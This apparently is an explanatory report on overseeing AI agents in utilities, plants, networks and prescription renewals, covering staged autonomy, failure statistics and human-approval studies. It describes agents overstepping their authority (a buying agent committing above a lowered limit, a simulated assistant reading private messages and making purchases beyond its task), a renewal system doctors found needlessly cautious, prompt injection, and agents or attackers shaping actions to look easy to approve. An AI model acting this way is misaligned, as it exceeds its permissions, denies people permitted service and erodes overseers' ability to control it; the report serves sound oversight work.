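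Errors can still spread between an operator's own agents. One remedy is a structured handoff, in which agents exchange fixed fields instead of free text. If the scheduler sends "station 14 needs attention soon", the maintenance agent has to infer the fault and the deadline. Making both required fields lets the software reject the message until they are filled in.

Fixed fields are less reliable between organisations. A utility might use "deadline" to mean when work must start, while a contractor uses it to mean when work must be finished. Their agents would exchange a valid message but interpret it differently, so the organisations need to agree on definitions as well as formats.

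Mistakes are also harder to undo when they involve another organisation. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical buying agent with a $20,000 limit. A manager lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days, but the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it commits the company to a price above the new limit. The manager cannot simply cancel the purchase, because the seller now has an agreement. The agent should have checked its limit again just before committing, and a cooling-off period would have given the manager time to object.

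Agents can also cause harm in combination, even when each one follows its instructions. Reid and colleagues mention agents that draw on the same reservoir or transmission line. If ten companies each let an agent use 12% of a line's spare capacity, the agents could together try to use 120% of it, and no company would see the problem in its own logs.

The researchers cite simulations in which language-model agents shared a renewable resource, such as a fishery. In most rounds the agents quickly exhausted it, even though a sustainable strategy was available. A simulated fishery is only loosely comparable to a power grid, where equipment and market rules already limit what participants can do. The result is still a good reason for someone who can see total demand to enforce quotas, since a company that restrains its own agent may just leave more for other companies' agents to take.

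### Controls that remain without a common authority

In an open environment, an operator may not know who controls the other agent, or even whether it is an agent. Reid and colleagues recommend assuming that any counterparty could be hostile. They say the operator can then either restrict its own agent to a narrow task or let a more capable agent deal with others that have voluntarily adopted the same standards for identity and trust.

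At present, an essential service is better off giving its agent a narrow task. A water utility's fault-reporting agent, for example, might accept a location, a type of fault and a photograph, and create a draft ticket. It would not follow links, read other tickets or dispatch a crew. It would treat any instructions in a customer's message as information about the fault rather than follow them. Testers would pose as hostile customers before launch. If someone manipulated the agent, the likely result would be a false ticket.

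Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 attempts to manipulate AI agents through prompt injection in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The count does not show how many attempts succeeded, and a network built for agents probably attracts more attempts than a water company's website would.

Thousands of false tickets could still overwhelm the staff who check them. A daily limit for each agent would do little if one person can run many agents under different names. On Moltbook, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. The utility is better placed than a social network because most of its legitimate users have customer accounts, so it can limit reports by account. It would need a separate route for passers-by, who may be the first to see a burst main.

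Voluntary standards could eventually give operators more options. Technical standards for proving an agent's identity already exist, but no widely trusted organisation issues the credentials. Even if one did, it would be difficult to tell everyone promptly when a credential was no longer valid. Reid and colleagues also found no body able to halt a failure that spreads across several platforms, and no reputation system in use that meets their requirements for resisting fake identities. An operator cannot buy or build these alone, but it can support work on them through standards bodies.

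Reid and colleagues offer their controls as options to choose from. Much of their evidence comes from simulations and security demonstrations. Restricting an agent's task is easier to rely on than most of their other controls, because it does not depend on the other party's honesty or on infrastructure that nobody has built.

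## Raising autonomy in stages: testing and deployment cases

After approving an AI agent for a trial, an operator still has to decide when to give it more authority. The usual approach has five stages: simulation, a parallel trial, advice to staff, action after approval, and supervised closed-loop control within limits. This sequence combines practices from several deployments, and none of their operators reports using all five stages in exactly this form.

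### What each stage can establish

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence for moving on | Reasons to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Controls a software model of the equipment | The model reproduces past records, and the agent stays within limits in normal and emergency scenarios | The real plant behaves differently from the model |
| Parallel trial | Receives live data but cannot act | Staff can explain its disagreements with them and find none dangerous | A dangerous choice, or one that nobody can explain |
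| Advice to staff | Recommends actions that staff carry out | Results match or beat the old method, and staff rarely have to correct the advice | Staff reject more of the advice, or results get worse |
| Action after approval | Carries out each action once a person approves it | Commands reach the equipment as approved, and few need rejecting | A harmful command passes review |
| Supervised closed-loop control | Acts by itself within limits while staff watch | A long record within narrow limits supports slightly wider ones | A breached limit, repeated overrides, or a change to the plant or the model |

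Engineers should test the simulator before they test the agent. The simulator could run 30,000 nights with fairly little computing, but if it underestimates how fast a tank empties, all the results share the error. At the water utility, engineers could feed in last year's pump settings and compare the predicted tank levels with the recorded ones. They can then simulate a burst main or a failed sensor to test the agent, since nobody would cause these failures on the real network. CISA also advises operators to consider test infrastructure before they connect AI to production systems.

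Agreement with staff is a poor criterion for passing a parallel trial, because an agent that always agreed with them would save no electricity. Staff learn more by sorting the disagreements into better, equivalent, worse and dangerous choices. The trial also can't reveal problems that build up from day to day, because each evening's tank levels result from the schedule that staff chose the night before. If the agent's schedules would leave the tanks slightly lower every night, the decline would never appear. Engineers can partly correct for this by running a week of the agent's schedules through the simulator and carrying the tank levels over from day to day.

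The advisory stage is the first to produce real results, but only for the recommendations that staff accept. If staff reject 8 schedules out of 100 and the other 92 work well, the utility has learned how the agent and staff perform together. It knows little about how the 8 rejected schedules would have worked, so it should keep them and examine them later.

When the agent acts after a person approves, the utility also tests the agent's connection to the equipment. A person keying in a pump speed may notice a misplaced decimal point that software would send. Under closed-loop control, the next stage, the agent acts without waiting for approval, and the utility might begin with one station and a narrow range of speeds. CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop and keeping a way to revert to conventional automation or manual operation.

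Before the trial starts, the utility should write down what would make it return the agent to a lower level of autonomy, because a team that has worked on an agent for a year will be tempted to explain away one bad night.

### Google's move from advice to direct control

Google's data centres are an early example of the last step. From 2016 an AI system recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and managers decided whether to use them. *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2018) put the energy savings in those cooling systems at around 40%. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), the company's own account, announced in August 2018 that a newer system was controlling the cooling directly at several sites.

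The developers moved to closed-loop control because data-centre staff had told them that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. This is a good reason to want closed-loop control, but it doesn't show whether it is safe.

Every five minutes, software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discards actions in which it has low confidence and chooses one that saves energy within its safety constraints. A local control system checks the instruction against its own constraints before carrying it out. Staff can switch from AI control to conventional rules at any time, and the system automatically switches to a neutral state if the constraints are breached. Google also kept the controller within a narrower range than it could have used,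 accepting smaller savings.

Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later, which they attribute to additional data. They measured the improvement against the sites' past performance rather than against similar sites running without AI at the same time, so weather or equipment changes may explain part of it. They describe the system as safe and dependable but do not say how often staff overrode it or how often it switched to the neutral state, so outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards prevented problems or were never needed.

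### A distillation column in Japan

The industrial case reported in the most detail is a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where a learned controller operates a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Control-room staff previously adjusted two of the column's valves by hand because conventional automation could not handle sudden changes in the weather. The plant belonged to JSR at the time of the first trial and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa, which supplied the controller, published all the accounts of the case, two of them jointly with the plant's owner.

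Preparation took well over a year. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the controller in it. They checked it against past operating data, including how it would have acted when problems occurred. They then fed it real-time data and asked experienced staff whether they were satisfied with its instructions. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, which includes interviews with plant staff, adds that people entered the controller's values by hand before the companies let it operate the valves itself.

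The controller ran the column for 35 consecutive days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The plant's existing interlocks, which block unsafe operations, stayed in place, and the companies had planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. The products met their quality standards, and the companies reported in their joint announcement that "basically, no human intervention was required".

According to the staff interviews, one employee received several phone calls during the 35 days from colleagues asking whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The calls do not contradict the announcement, since asking to stop the AI is different from stopping it. But they suggest that some staff were unsure of their authority to intervene, which a trial plan should settle before the first day.

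The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for most of a year before ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control and kept operation stable while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. It keeps the liquid level within 5% either side of the target, and staff hope to reduce this margin to about 2%.

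If the controller fails, staff can stop it and return to the ordinary control system. They would presumably have to adjust the valves by hand again, since that was the method the AI replaced. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, so this fallback could weaken the longer the controller works well.

The accounts do not give the number of alarms, overrides or stops. One employee rated the controller's reliability at 100%, which shows that staff trust it but does not replace a count. The case is still fairly strong evidence that a learned controller can run one difficult process for a long time with existing safety equipment in place.

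### The Fadhili gas plant

Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several learned controllers using the same algorithm were operating the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Engineers trained the controllers in a simulator, evaluated their reliability and connected them to a control system that kept the plant's existing safety functions. They introduced the controllers in three phases, each covering more of the process.

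Yokogawa claims that use of steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the unwanted gases, fell by 10% to 15% and electricity use by around 5%. It also claims a "significant decrease" in manual intervention. An Aramco executive welcomes the project in the announcement but does not mention these figures, so they remain the vendor's claims. Yokogawa calls them initial results and says a detailed evaluation is under way.

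The announcement does not say how long the controllers had been running, how far they could move the equipment or how often staff still intervened. A fall from 100 interventions a day to 50 and a fall from 10 to 1 would both be significant, but the two plants would need very different staffing. Expanding in phases is sensible, but controllers that worked well alone can still disturb one another once connected, so the last phase needs its own trial even if the first two went well.

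### Self-healing networks at Telstra

Telstra (2026) announced in March that it had worked with Red Hat, Dell Technologies and Cisco to test an AI system for repairing its network. The AI detected and resolved an unplanned infrastructure outage by itself in a live "telco cloud", the computing system that runs a telecommunications company's network software. Telstra calls this a proof of concept for future operations.

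Red Hat, which supplies technology for the project, says the system moved critical network applications to healthy infrastructure "in just minutes". Dell Technologies, another supplier, argues that older self-healing software, which follows fixed rules, is not flexible enough for increasingly complex networks. The speed is encouraging, but the system also has to avoid changing healthy equipment. ADAPT's *How Telstra drives network leadership and product innovation with AI powered resilience* reports that Telstra processes around 100 million network events a day. If the system wrongly acted on one event in a million, it would make 100 unnecessary changes a day.

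Telstra executives told ADAPT that the company still needed human oversight and had not achieved full closed-loop automation. The article is undated, so they may have said this before the trial. Even if they said it afterwards, a successful demonstration would be compatible with human oversight in daily operations.

Optus, another Australian network, tested a different kind of automation under more controlled conditions. *Optus trials Nokia automation to restore mobile coverage* (Mitchell, 2026) describes live tests in Sydney and Brisbane during planned outages of mobile sites. The software restored up to 47% of the lost coverage area and up to 50% of the affected connections, though these are the best results rather than averages. Planned outages are a useful step between simulation and a real emergency because engineers can repeat them with staff standing by, but they don't test how the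 software handles an unexpected failure.

Neither trial involved an electricity grid, and no other case here shows a grid operator using a language-model agent. The case closest to a high-stakes language-model agent comes from health care.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing whether a conversational AI system from Doctronic, a company, can renew prescriptions. Unlike the industrial operators, the state has published its detailed conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is titled a draft but has signatures from October 2025. The agreement runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot in January in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*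 (2026).

The system can renew about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed them. It cannot start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle. The system compares this with a dispensing record, asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health, then renews the prescription or refers the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor to take over.

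Under the agreement, the system gains autonomy as it handles more patients. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the system sends renewals by itself and doctors review them all afterwards. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Doctronic must report several measures, including how often doctors agree with the system, but the agreement sets no thresholds they must meet. The state can cancel the agreement at any time for any reason, including poor performance.

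Accounts differ on what the 250 refers to. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* and the Dutch publication ICT&health's *AI schrijft zelfstandig herhaalmedicatie voor* both describe 250 reviews per drug class, while the agreement refers to 250 patients in total. The difference matters because 250 patients spread evenly over 190 drugs would give little more than one test per drug.

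Doctronic supported its proposal with its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The system's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. But diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether an old prescription is still suitable, so most of the relevant evidence had to come from the pilot.

Early results appeared in Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), an October news report from Hungary. The system proposed renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those proposals. In the remaining cases it asked for more information or a closer check, which doctors considered overcautious 31% of the time. For every 1,000 renewal requests, that is about 65 proposed renewals that doctors disagreed with and about 87 delays they considered needless.

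Those 65 cases matter most for safety. Some may have been minor differences of opinion, since doctors also disagree with each other, but without a breakdown by seriousness, 91% agreement is a weak argument for letting the system send renewals before anyone reviews them. Origo also notes that the results cover a limited number of cases. As of October, doctors still had to approve every renewal.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and recommended immediate suspension. It argued that every renewal requires clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the federal drug regulator had signalled it did not plan to intervene, so the state has most of the responsibility for oversight.

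The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy answered some of the criticism in May. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that pharmacists and telehealth companies already renew some prescriptions with limited information, and that patients suffer when they run out of medicine. However, it concedes that pharmacists may know the patient, and that missing records matter most in long-term illness. A dispensing record shows which drugs a patient collected, but not a recent kidney test or a hospital doctor's decision to stop a drug. If a reviewing doctor sees only that record, the doctor and the AI could agree and both be wrong.

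The office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and adding checks for other drugs. For some blood thinners, the checks included a 30-day first supply and a doctor's visit at around day 90. The office also recommended encouraging, but not requiring, patients to share their full medical records. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), the state kept the pilot and dropped two drugs. Other operators could likewise reduce an agent's authority over its riskiest cases while continuing the rest of the trial.

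Utah approved three more health pilots in October 2026. Nolla Health's system can prescribe eight topical acne treatments. Doctors review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, those for the next 400 after they are issued, and at least 10% a month from then on. Nolla met the licensing board before launch, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. August AI will renew existing prescriptions, which will be reviewed before issue at first and after issue in later phases, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). HealthDay reports that August AI needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight. This is better than reducing oversight automatically after a set number of patients, because someone has to look at the results first.

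### What 250 clean cases would prove

If doctors had reviewed 250 renewals and found no dangerous ones, the true rate of dangerous renewals could still be above zero. A short calculation can estimate how high it might be.

If cases are independent and each has the same probability *p* of failure, the probability of *n* cases with no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound on the failure rate the rule of three. For 250 cases with no failure, the bound is 1.2%. If the true failure rate were 1.2%, 250 cases would pass without a failure about one time in 20, and less often at higher rates.

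The table applies the rule to the trials above, assuming in each case that reviewers found no failures at all.

| Clean cases | Where the number comes from | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | Three-month parallel trial of the pump scheduler, one schedule a night | 3.3% |
| 100 | Nolla, review before issue | 3% |
| 250 | Doctronic, review before issue | 1.2% |
| 500 | Nolla, both stages of full review | 0.6% |
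| 1,250 | Doctronic, both stages of full review | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | Needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |

The water utility would need about 82 years to run 30,000 nightly schedules. Live trials alone therefore cannot show that serious failures are extremely rare, so operators also need limits outside the agent that make its mistakes less harmful.

A trial with one failure is still useful, but it gives a higher upper bound on the failure rate. One failure in 250 cases gives a bound of about 1.9%, compared with 1.2% for no failures. These figures assume that reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only 80% of failures, the bound for 250 cases with no observed failures rises to 1.5%.

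The cases must also resemble those the agent will handle later. Utah's AI office acknowledges an unknown self-selection bias among the pilot's users. If the first 250 patients are younger and healthier than later ones, their results will make the system look safer than it is.

Reviewing a sample is weaker still for catching rare mistakes. Suppose a system issues 1,000 renewals in a month and 5 are dangerous. A random 10% sample has about a 41% chance of including any of them. The sample would give a fairly good estimate of how often a common fault occurs, such as an incomplete medical history, but the operator needs another way to find rare mistakes, such as reports from pharmacists.

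### Why control decisions are not independent trials

Google's controller acts every five minutes, or 288 times a day, so it makes 30,000 decisions in about 104 days. Going 104 days without a failure would not show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, because consecutive decisions share the same weather, equipment and sensor faults. If the controller could not handle a severe heatwave, it would still make 30,000 decisions without a failure in a mild spring, because it would not face those conditions.

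A rough correction for this is to count *n* decisions as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones, where *m* is the number of decisions in each group and *r* is the correlation between decisions in the same group. If each day's 288 decisions form a group and the correlation is 0.1 (an invented figure), the 30,000 decisions count as about 1,010, and the upper bound rises from 0.01% to about 0.3%. This correction is still too small, because it treats each day as independent of the next.

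The water utility should measure failures per night rather than per pump action. Its scheduler would control about 180,000 pump actions in three months, and counting each one might put the failure rate below 0.002%. Counting the 90 nightly schedules gives an upper bound of 3.3%, or roughly one bad night a month, which is much more useful to a manager deciding whether to let the agent act.

It also helps to count difficult events separately. If the three months included four storms and the agent handled them all, its failure rate in storms could still be as high as 53%. (This comes from the full formula, because the 3/*n* shortcut does not work for such small numbers.) For one repaired outage, as in Telstra's demonstration, the upper bound is 95%. The Japanese trial became much more convincing once it ran past its first 35 days, mainly because the controller then had to deal with summer as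 well as winter.

Operators need to test a language-model agent on the same maintenance ticket repeatedly, to see whether its answer varies, and on different tickets, to see whether it can handle varied work. A utility that runs 50 tickets ten times each has 500 results but has tested the agent on only 50 different tickets. Reid and colleagues distinguish the ability to succeed at a task from the ability to succeed consistently, and note that language models are sensitive to small changes in wording. They describe such unreliability as scientifically difficult to characterise.

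### Starting the count again after an update

The rule of three applies to trials of a single system. A model update partly changes the system, so earlier trials are evidence about the new version only to the extent that it behaves like the old one. If nobody knows what changed, the cautious choice is to reset *n* to zero.

Operators can often do better by replaying saved cases. The utility could give the old and new versions the same 250 sets of tank levels and prices, then compare their schedules. If 12 schedules differ, staff can examine those 12. If none differ, the rule of three suggests that the versions would disagree on fewer than about 1.2% of similar cases. As in a parallel trial, the equipment never responds to the new version's choices, so replays can justify a shorter second trial but shouldn't replace it.

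The Japanese plant is an example of how easily versions of a control model can be confused. The 2023 announcement says that the same model could remain in use after modifications to the plant, but in the article with the staff interviews, Yokogawa describes a new, more stable version that started work in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both could be true if the old model still worked and the companies chose to improve it anyway. In that case, the 35-day trial tested the method and its safeguards, but not the exact version that later ran for most of a year. Staff now keep the current version available while they build its successor, so they can return to it if the new one performs poorly.

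Doctronic's proposal includes regular updates and further training on clinical outcomes. But its review phases depend on the number of patients since launch, not since the last update, so patient 1,251 could receive a renewal from a version that doctors had checked only by sampling. Restarting at least part of the full review after a substantial update would prevent this.

Frequent updates make it hard to build up evidence. If the water utility's supplier changed the model every month, no version would run for more than about 31 nights. Even if a version never failed in that time, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be near 10%.

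## Human approval and supervision

A few months of trials cannot show that an agent's serious mistakes are rare, so operators also rely on people to catch them. A person can approve each action before it takes effect, or supervise the agent and step in when something goes wrong. Official guidance recommends both. But in a large experiment published in August 2026, people approved most of the dangerous actions they were asked to review.

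### How an approval step works

Agent platforms from different companies handle approval in much the same way, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The agent pauses before a consequential action, presents structured information to a person, and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. Amazon Web Services offers one version in which the person confirms the action and another in which they can first change its details or add context.

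At the water utility, the scheduling agent would submit the next day's pump settings at 18:00, along with the tank levels and prices it used. Separate software would hold the schedule so the agent could not alter it after approval. The shift supervisor could approve, reject or change the schedule. After any change, the software should recalculate the forecast for the whole network, because pumping less at one station increases the load on others.

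Reviewers need to see what an action will do before they approve it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. The reports cover only failures, so they do not show how often a good prompt prevents damage.

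For a pump, "station 14 at 80% from 02:00" is a command, while "tank 6 falls to 31% by 05:00, against a minimum of 30%" is an effect. A program separate from the agent should calculate the effect. The AI company Anthropic uses a similar separation in its coding agent, Claude Code, where a second model can check actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the checking model is never given the agent's own explanations, because they could persuade it to make a wrong decision. Such explanations could also persuade a tired supervisor.

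The utility also has to decide how long the supervisor has to respond and what happens if they don't. If the schedule starts at 20:00, the supervisor has two hours but might spend them dealing with a burst main. The platforms resume only on a recorded decision, so an unanswered request has the same effect as a refusal. This is safe for the scheduler because the stations can keep following their existing fixed rules. It would be dangerous for an agent that needed approval to relieve rising pressure, so an action like that should not depend on anyone answering a prompt.

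Stopping an agent can also cause problems. When Claude Code runs with nobody available to answer, it shuts down after its checker has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total. If a pump scheduler shut down halfway through sending its commands, some stations would follow the new schedule and others the old one. The software should apply the whole schedule or none of it. An approval should also lapse if conditions change, for example if a tank's level at midnight is much lower than in the forecast the supervisor saw.

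### How supervision works

When the scheduler runs under supervision, the shift supervisor watches a display and relies on alarms to flag problems. To take over, the supervisor must first block the agent's commands, so that the two do not control the same pump at once, and then work out what is happening.

Supervisors may need some time to take over from an agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how people lose "situation awareness", their perception and understanding of what a system is doing, when they only watch it. A supervisor who chose the pump speeds an hour ago knows why each pump is running, but one who has only watched must find out which pumps are on, what the agent was trying to achieve and what it was about to do next. A display of the agent's planned actions would help them catch up.

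The utility can use the time needed to take over to decide when an alarm should sound:

alarm level = minimum level + (rate of fall × time to take over)

Suppose the supervisor needs 5 minutes to notice the alarm, 20 to understand the situation and 10 to correct it. These figures are invented, and a utility should measure its own in drills. If a tank's minimum level is 30% and it is falling by 6 percentage points an hour, the alarm must sound at 33.5% or higher. If a burst main empties the tank at 30 points an hour, the alarm must sound at 47.5% or higher.

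An alarm fixed at 47.5% would probably sound on many ordinary nights, and staff would learn to ignore it. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that constant alerts can overwhelm staff and delay their response. An alarm that compares how fast the tank's level is falling with the forecast rate could detect the burst early without sounding every time the level is low.

### How much review 2,000 actions need

If the supervisor separately approved each of the scheduler's 2,000 daily pump actions and spent 30 seconds on each, the reviews would take 16.7 hours a day, more than two eight-hour shifts. Even at five seconds each, they would take almost three hours.

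If the supervisor reviews only the 5% of actions that the software rates riskiest, there are 100 to check, which takes 50 minutes. But the supervisor never sees the harmful actions that the software rates as low-risk. If 10 of the 2,000 actions are harmful and the software places 8 of them in the top 5%, the other two will take effect however carefully the supervisor works.

As with the prescription renewals, checking a small sample would rarely catch them. Checking a random 2% of the low-risk actions adds 19 minutes of review but has only about a 4% chance of including either one. The rating software may also fail at the same time as the agent. If a broken sensor reports that a tank is full, the agent may drain the tank and the software may rate this as safe. The agent and the software should use different sensors where possible.

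More review can also make each review worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a guard that sends a person 500 actions a day to review can be less safe than one that sends five, because the person stops paying attention. The paper's results come from modelling rather than a study of people, but experiments with people also suggest that attention declines.

### Evidence on approval fatigue

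Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong. Either can lead a reviewer to approve a request they should have rejected, and most of the studies below cannot separate the two.

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This is weaker evidence of approval fatigue than it looks, because users who review every request carefully could also approve 97% of them if that many are harmless.

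Anthropic's controlled experiment is more informative. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

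The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a shift supervisor. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to insert the command, and testers who got through 50 requests may have been those who read the requests least. Anthropic published the results to support making automated checks the default in place of manual approval. Even so, a clearly dangerous command should have been easy to spot, and a utility would need strong evidence of its own before assuming its staff would do much better.

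These rates change the review-load calculation. If the supervisor checked all 2,000 pump actions and caught 5% of the harmful ones, they would catch on average 0.5 of the 10. If they saw only the riskiest 100, in sessions short enough to keep the catch rate at 17%, they would catch about 1.4 of the 8 sent to them. Filtering would nearly triple the number caught, but more than eight harmful actions would still get through. (A coding test cannot predict the rates for pumps. The comparison only shows that a shorter queue can be safer even when the filter misses things.)

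*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the task required, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

One group approved or rejected every action, spending about eight seconds on each decision, and allowed 40% of the unnecessary ones. For a second group, an AI model first filtered the 18 actions and sent 10 for approval, including all 7 unnecessary ones. This group allowed 46% of the unnecessary actions.

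A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions they were asked about. Yan added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, which makes comparisons with the other groups less reliable.

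Some of these approvals were probably sensible. In the group that reviewed everything, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. The experiment measured whether an action was part of the task, not whether it was harmful. Eighteen actions are also too few to learn much about fatigue. The results are still a warning for operators, because a supervisor could approve a reasonable-looking change that nobody had asked the agent to make.

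Attackers may exploit these habits. *The Singapore Consensus* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. Mitchell and colleagues say an agent could learn to do something similar without an attacker, because a supplier that trains its model on users' approvals may reward plans that are easy to approve rather than right. They have not demonstrated this risk, but an operator could still reasonably refuse to let its approvals count as proof of good work.

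### Loss of manual skill

CISA's concern that staff may lose their manual skills is an old one. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem as an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operators are for the rare occasions when they have to intervene.

Evidence that AI agents have this effect in control rooms is thin. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies linking AI use to weaker critical thinking and poorer detection of abnormalities, and initial evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model had lower brain connectivity. But writing an essay is very different from restoring pressure after a burst main, and lower connectivity during a task does not show that someone has lost a skill. The older reasoning is more persuasive. People get worse at tasks they stop practising, and operators lose that practice when an agent does the task well.

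Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do their tasks without AI. If each of the utility's five shift supervisors planned the pumps by hand for one night a month, the agent would be off for 60 nights a year. If the agent normally cuts the electricity bill by 10%, those nights would reduce that saving by about 1.6 percentage points. That seems worthwhile to know that five people can still run the network. Practice on a simulator would use less electricity, but the staff would also learn the simulator's errors.

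### What clinicians wanted before trusting an agent

Health care has long required professionals to sign for decisions. In interviews by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues, published in February 2026, one researcher described current clinical systems as "0% autonomous" because a physician was always involved. Participants saw agents working best in documentation and administration, but they described tight limits even there.

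One system helps clinicians set up deep brain stimulation, a treatment that uses implanted electrodes. A participant said it had cut the work per patient from 15 minutes to 5, and that the clinician still reviewed the settings before they took effect. Requiring human approval can therefore preserve most of the time saving, at least when each decision is large enough to justify several minutes.

Participants said that clinicians' trust depended on:

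- clear responsibility if something went wrong
- being able to see why the system made a recommendation
- reliable performance over time
- a good fit with existing work
- openness about the supplier's commercial motives

Reliability was particularly difficult. The head of a health-care AI company said that clinicians "want determinism" and will trust a system only so far if it is sometimes wrong. Another participant described asking a group of agents to find suitable clinical trials and getting four one time and none another time for the same patient. US malpractice law can also hold clinicians responsible for following harmful AI advice or for ignoring helpful advice.

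The sample limits what can be learned about clinicians from these interviews. The study lists only two of its 20 participants as clinical end users, a medical student and a nurse practitioner. Several others combined medicine with research, but many of the statements about what clinicians want came from developers and academics. The team recruited partly through participants' referrals, and front-line staff with little experience of AI were under-represented. The interviews ended before Utah announced its prescription pilot.

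The participants' wish to see the agent's reasoning calls for some caution. One of them pointed out that a user can trust something untrustworthy. Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations can be wrong, and can increase trust when it isn't warranted. A supervisor at the water utility would be safer checking the agent's forecast against the tank readings than judging whether its explanation sounds right.

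### Criteria for choosing a mode of oversight

Sharma and Pursiainen set out four modes of oversight for infrastructure. They add full automation and human command to the two modes already described.

| Mode | What people do | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | Nothing routinely; the system works within preset safety limits | Routine operation, or stabilising equipment faster than people can act |
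| Human supervision | Watch the system, and interrupt or take over if necessary | Steady operation and predictive maintenance |
| Human approval | Authorise high-impact actions before they happen | Restoring or reconfiguring a service, where an error could cause major harm |
| Human command | Set goals, safety limits and the points at which the system must refer decisions to people | Crises and disaster recovery |

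The choice of supervision mode depends on how complex and risky the task is, how serious an error would be, how quickly someone must respond and how much information staff can absorb. Sharma and Pursiainen also list legal and ethical requirements and the relative strengths of people and machines. An operator can use several modes at once or switch between them.

These criteria can conflict. Balancing an electrical load within milliseconds happens too fast for human approval, but a mistake could spread through the grid. In this case Sharma and Pursiainen give priority to speed and accept full automation, provided that the system's design and safeguards assure its safety in place of human judgement.

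Human supervision is harder in a crisis. Sharma and Pursiainen want people in command because an unexpected event may exceed what the AI was built to handle, but they acknowledge that stress and information overload also impair people's decisions. A water utility could reduce this problem by deciding in advance which areas should keep their water in a shortage, instead of leaving the decision to whoever is on shift.

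Sharma and Pursiainen's sector recommendations are mainly about robots, such as drones that inspect power lines and machines that crawl through pipes. They favour supervision for routine inspection of water systems, and approval where an intervention could affect safety or continuity of service. For the pump scheduler, this suggests requiring approval for any schedule that would bring a tank close to its minimum level and supervising the rest. The framework is conceptual and they did not test it, so it is more useful for identifying questions than for answering them.

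### Does human review fail at machine speed?

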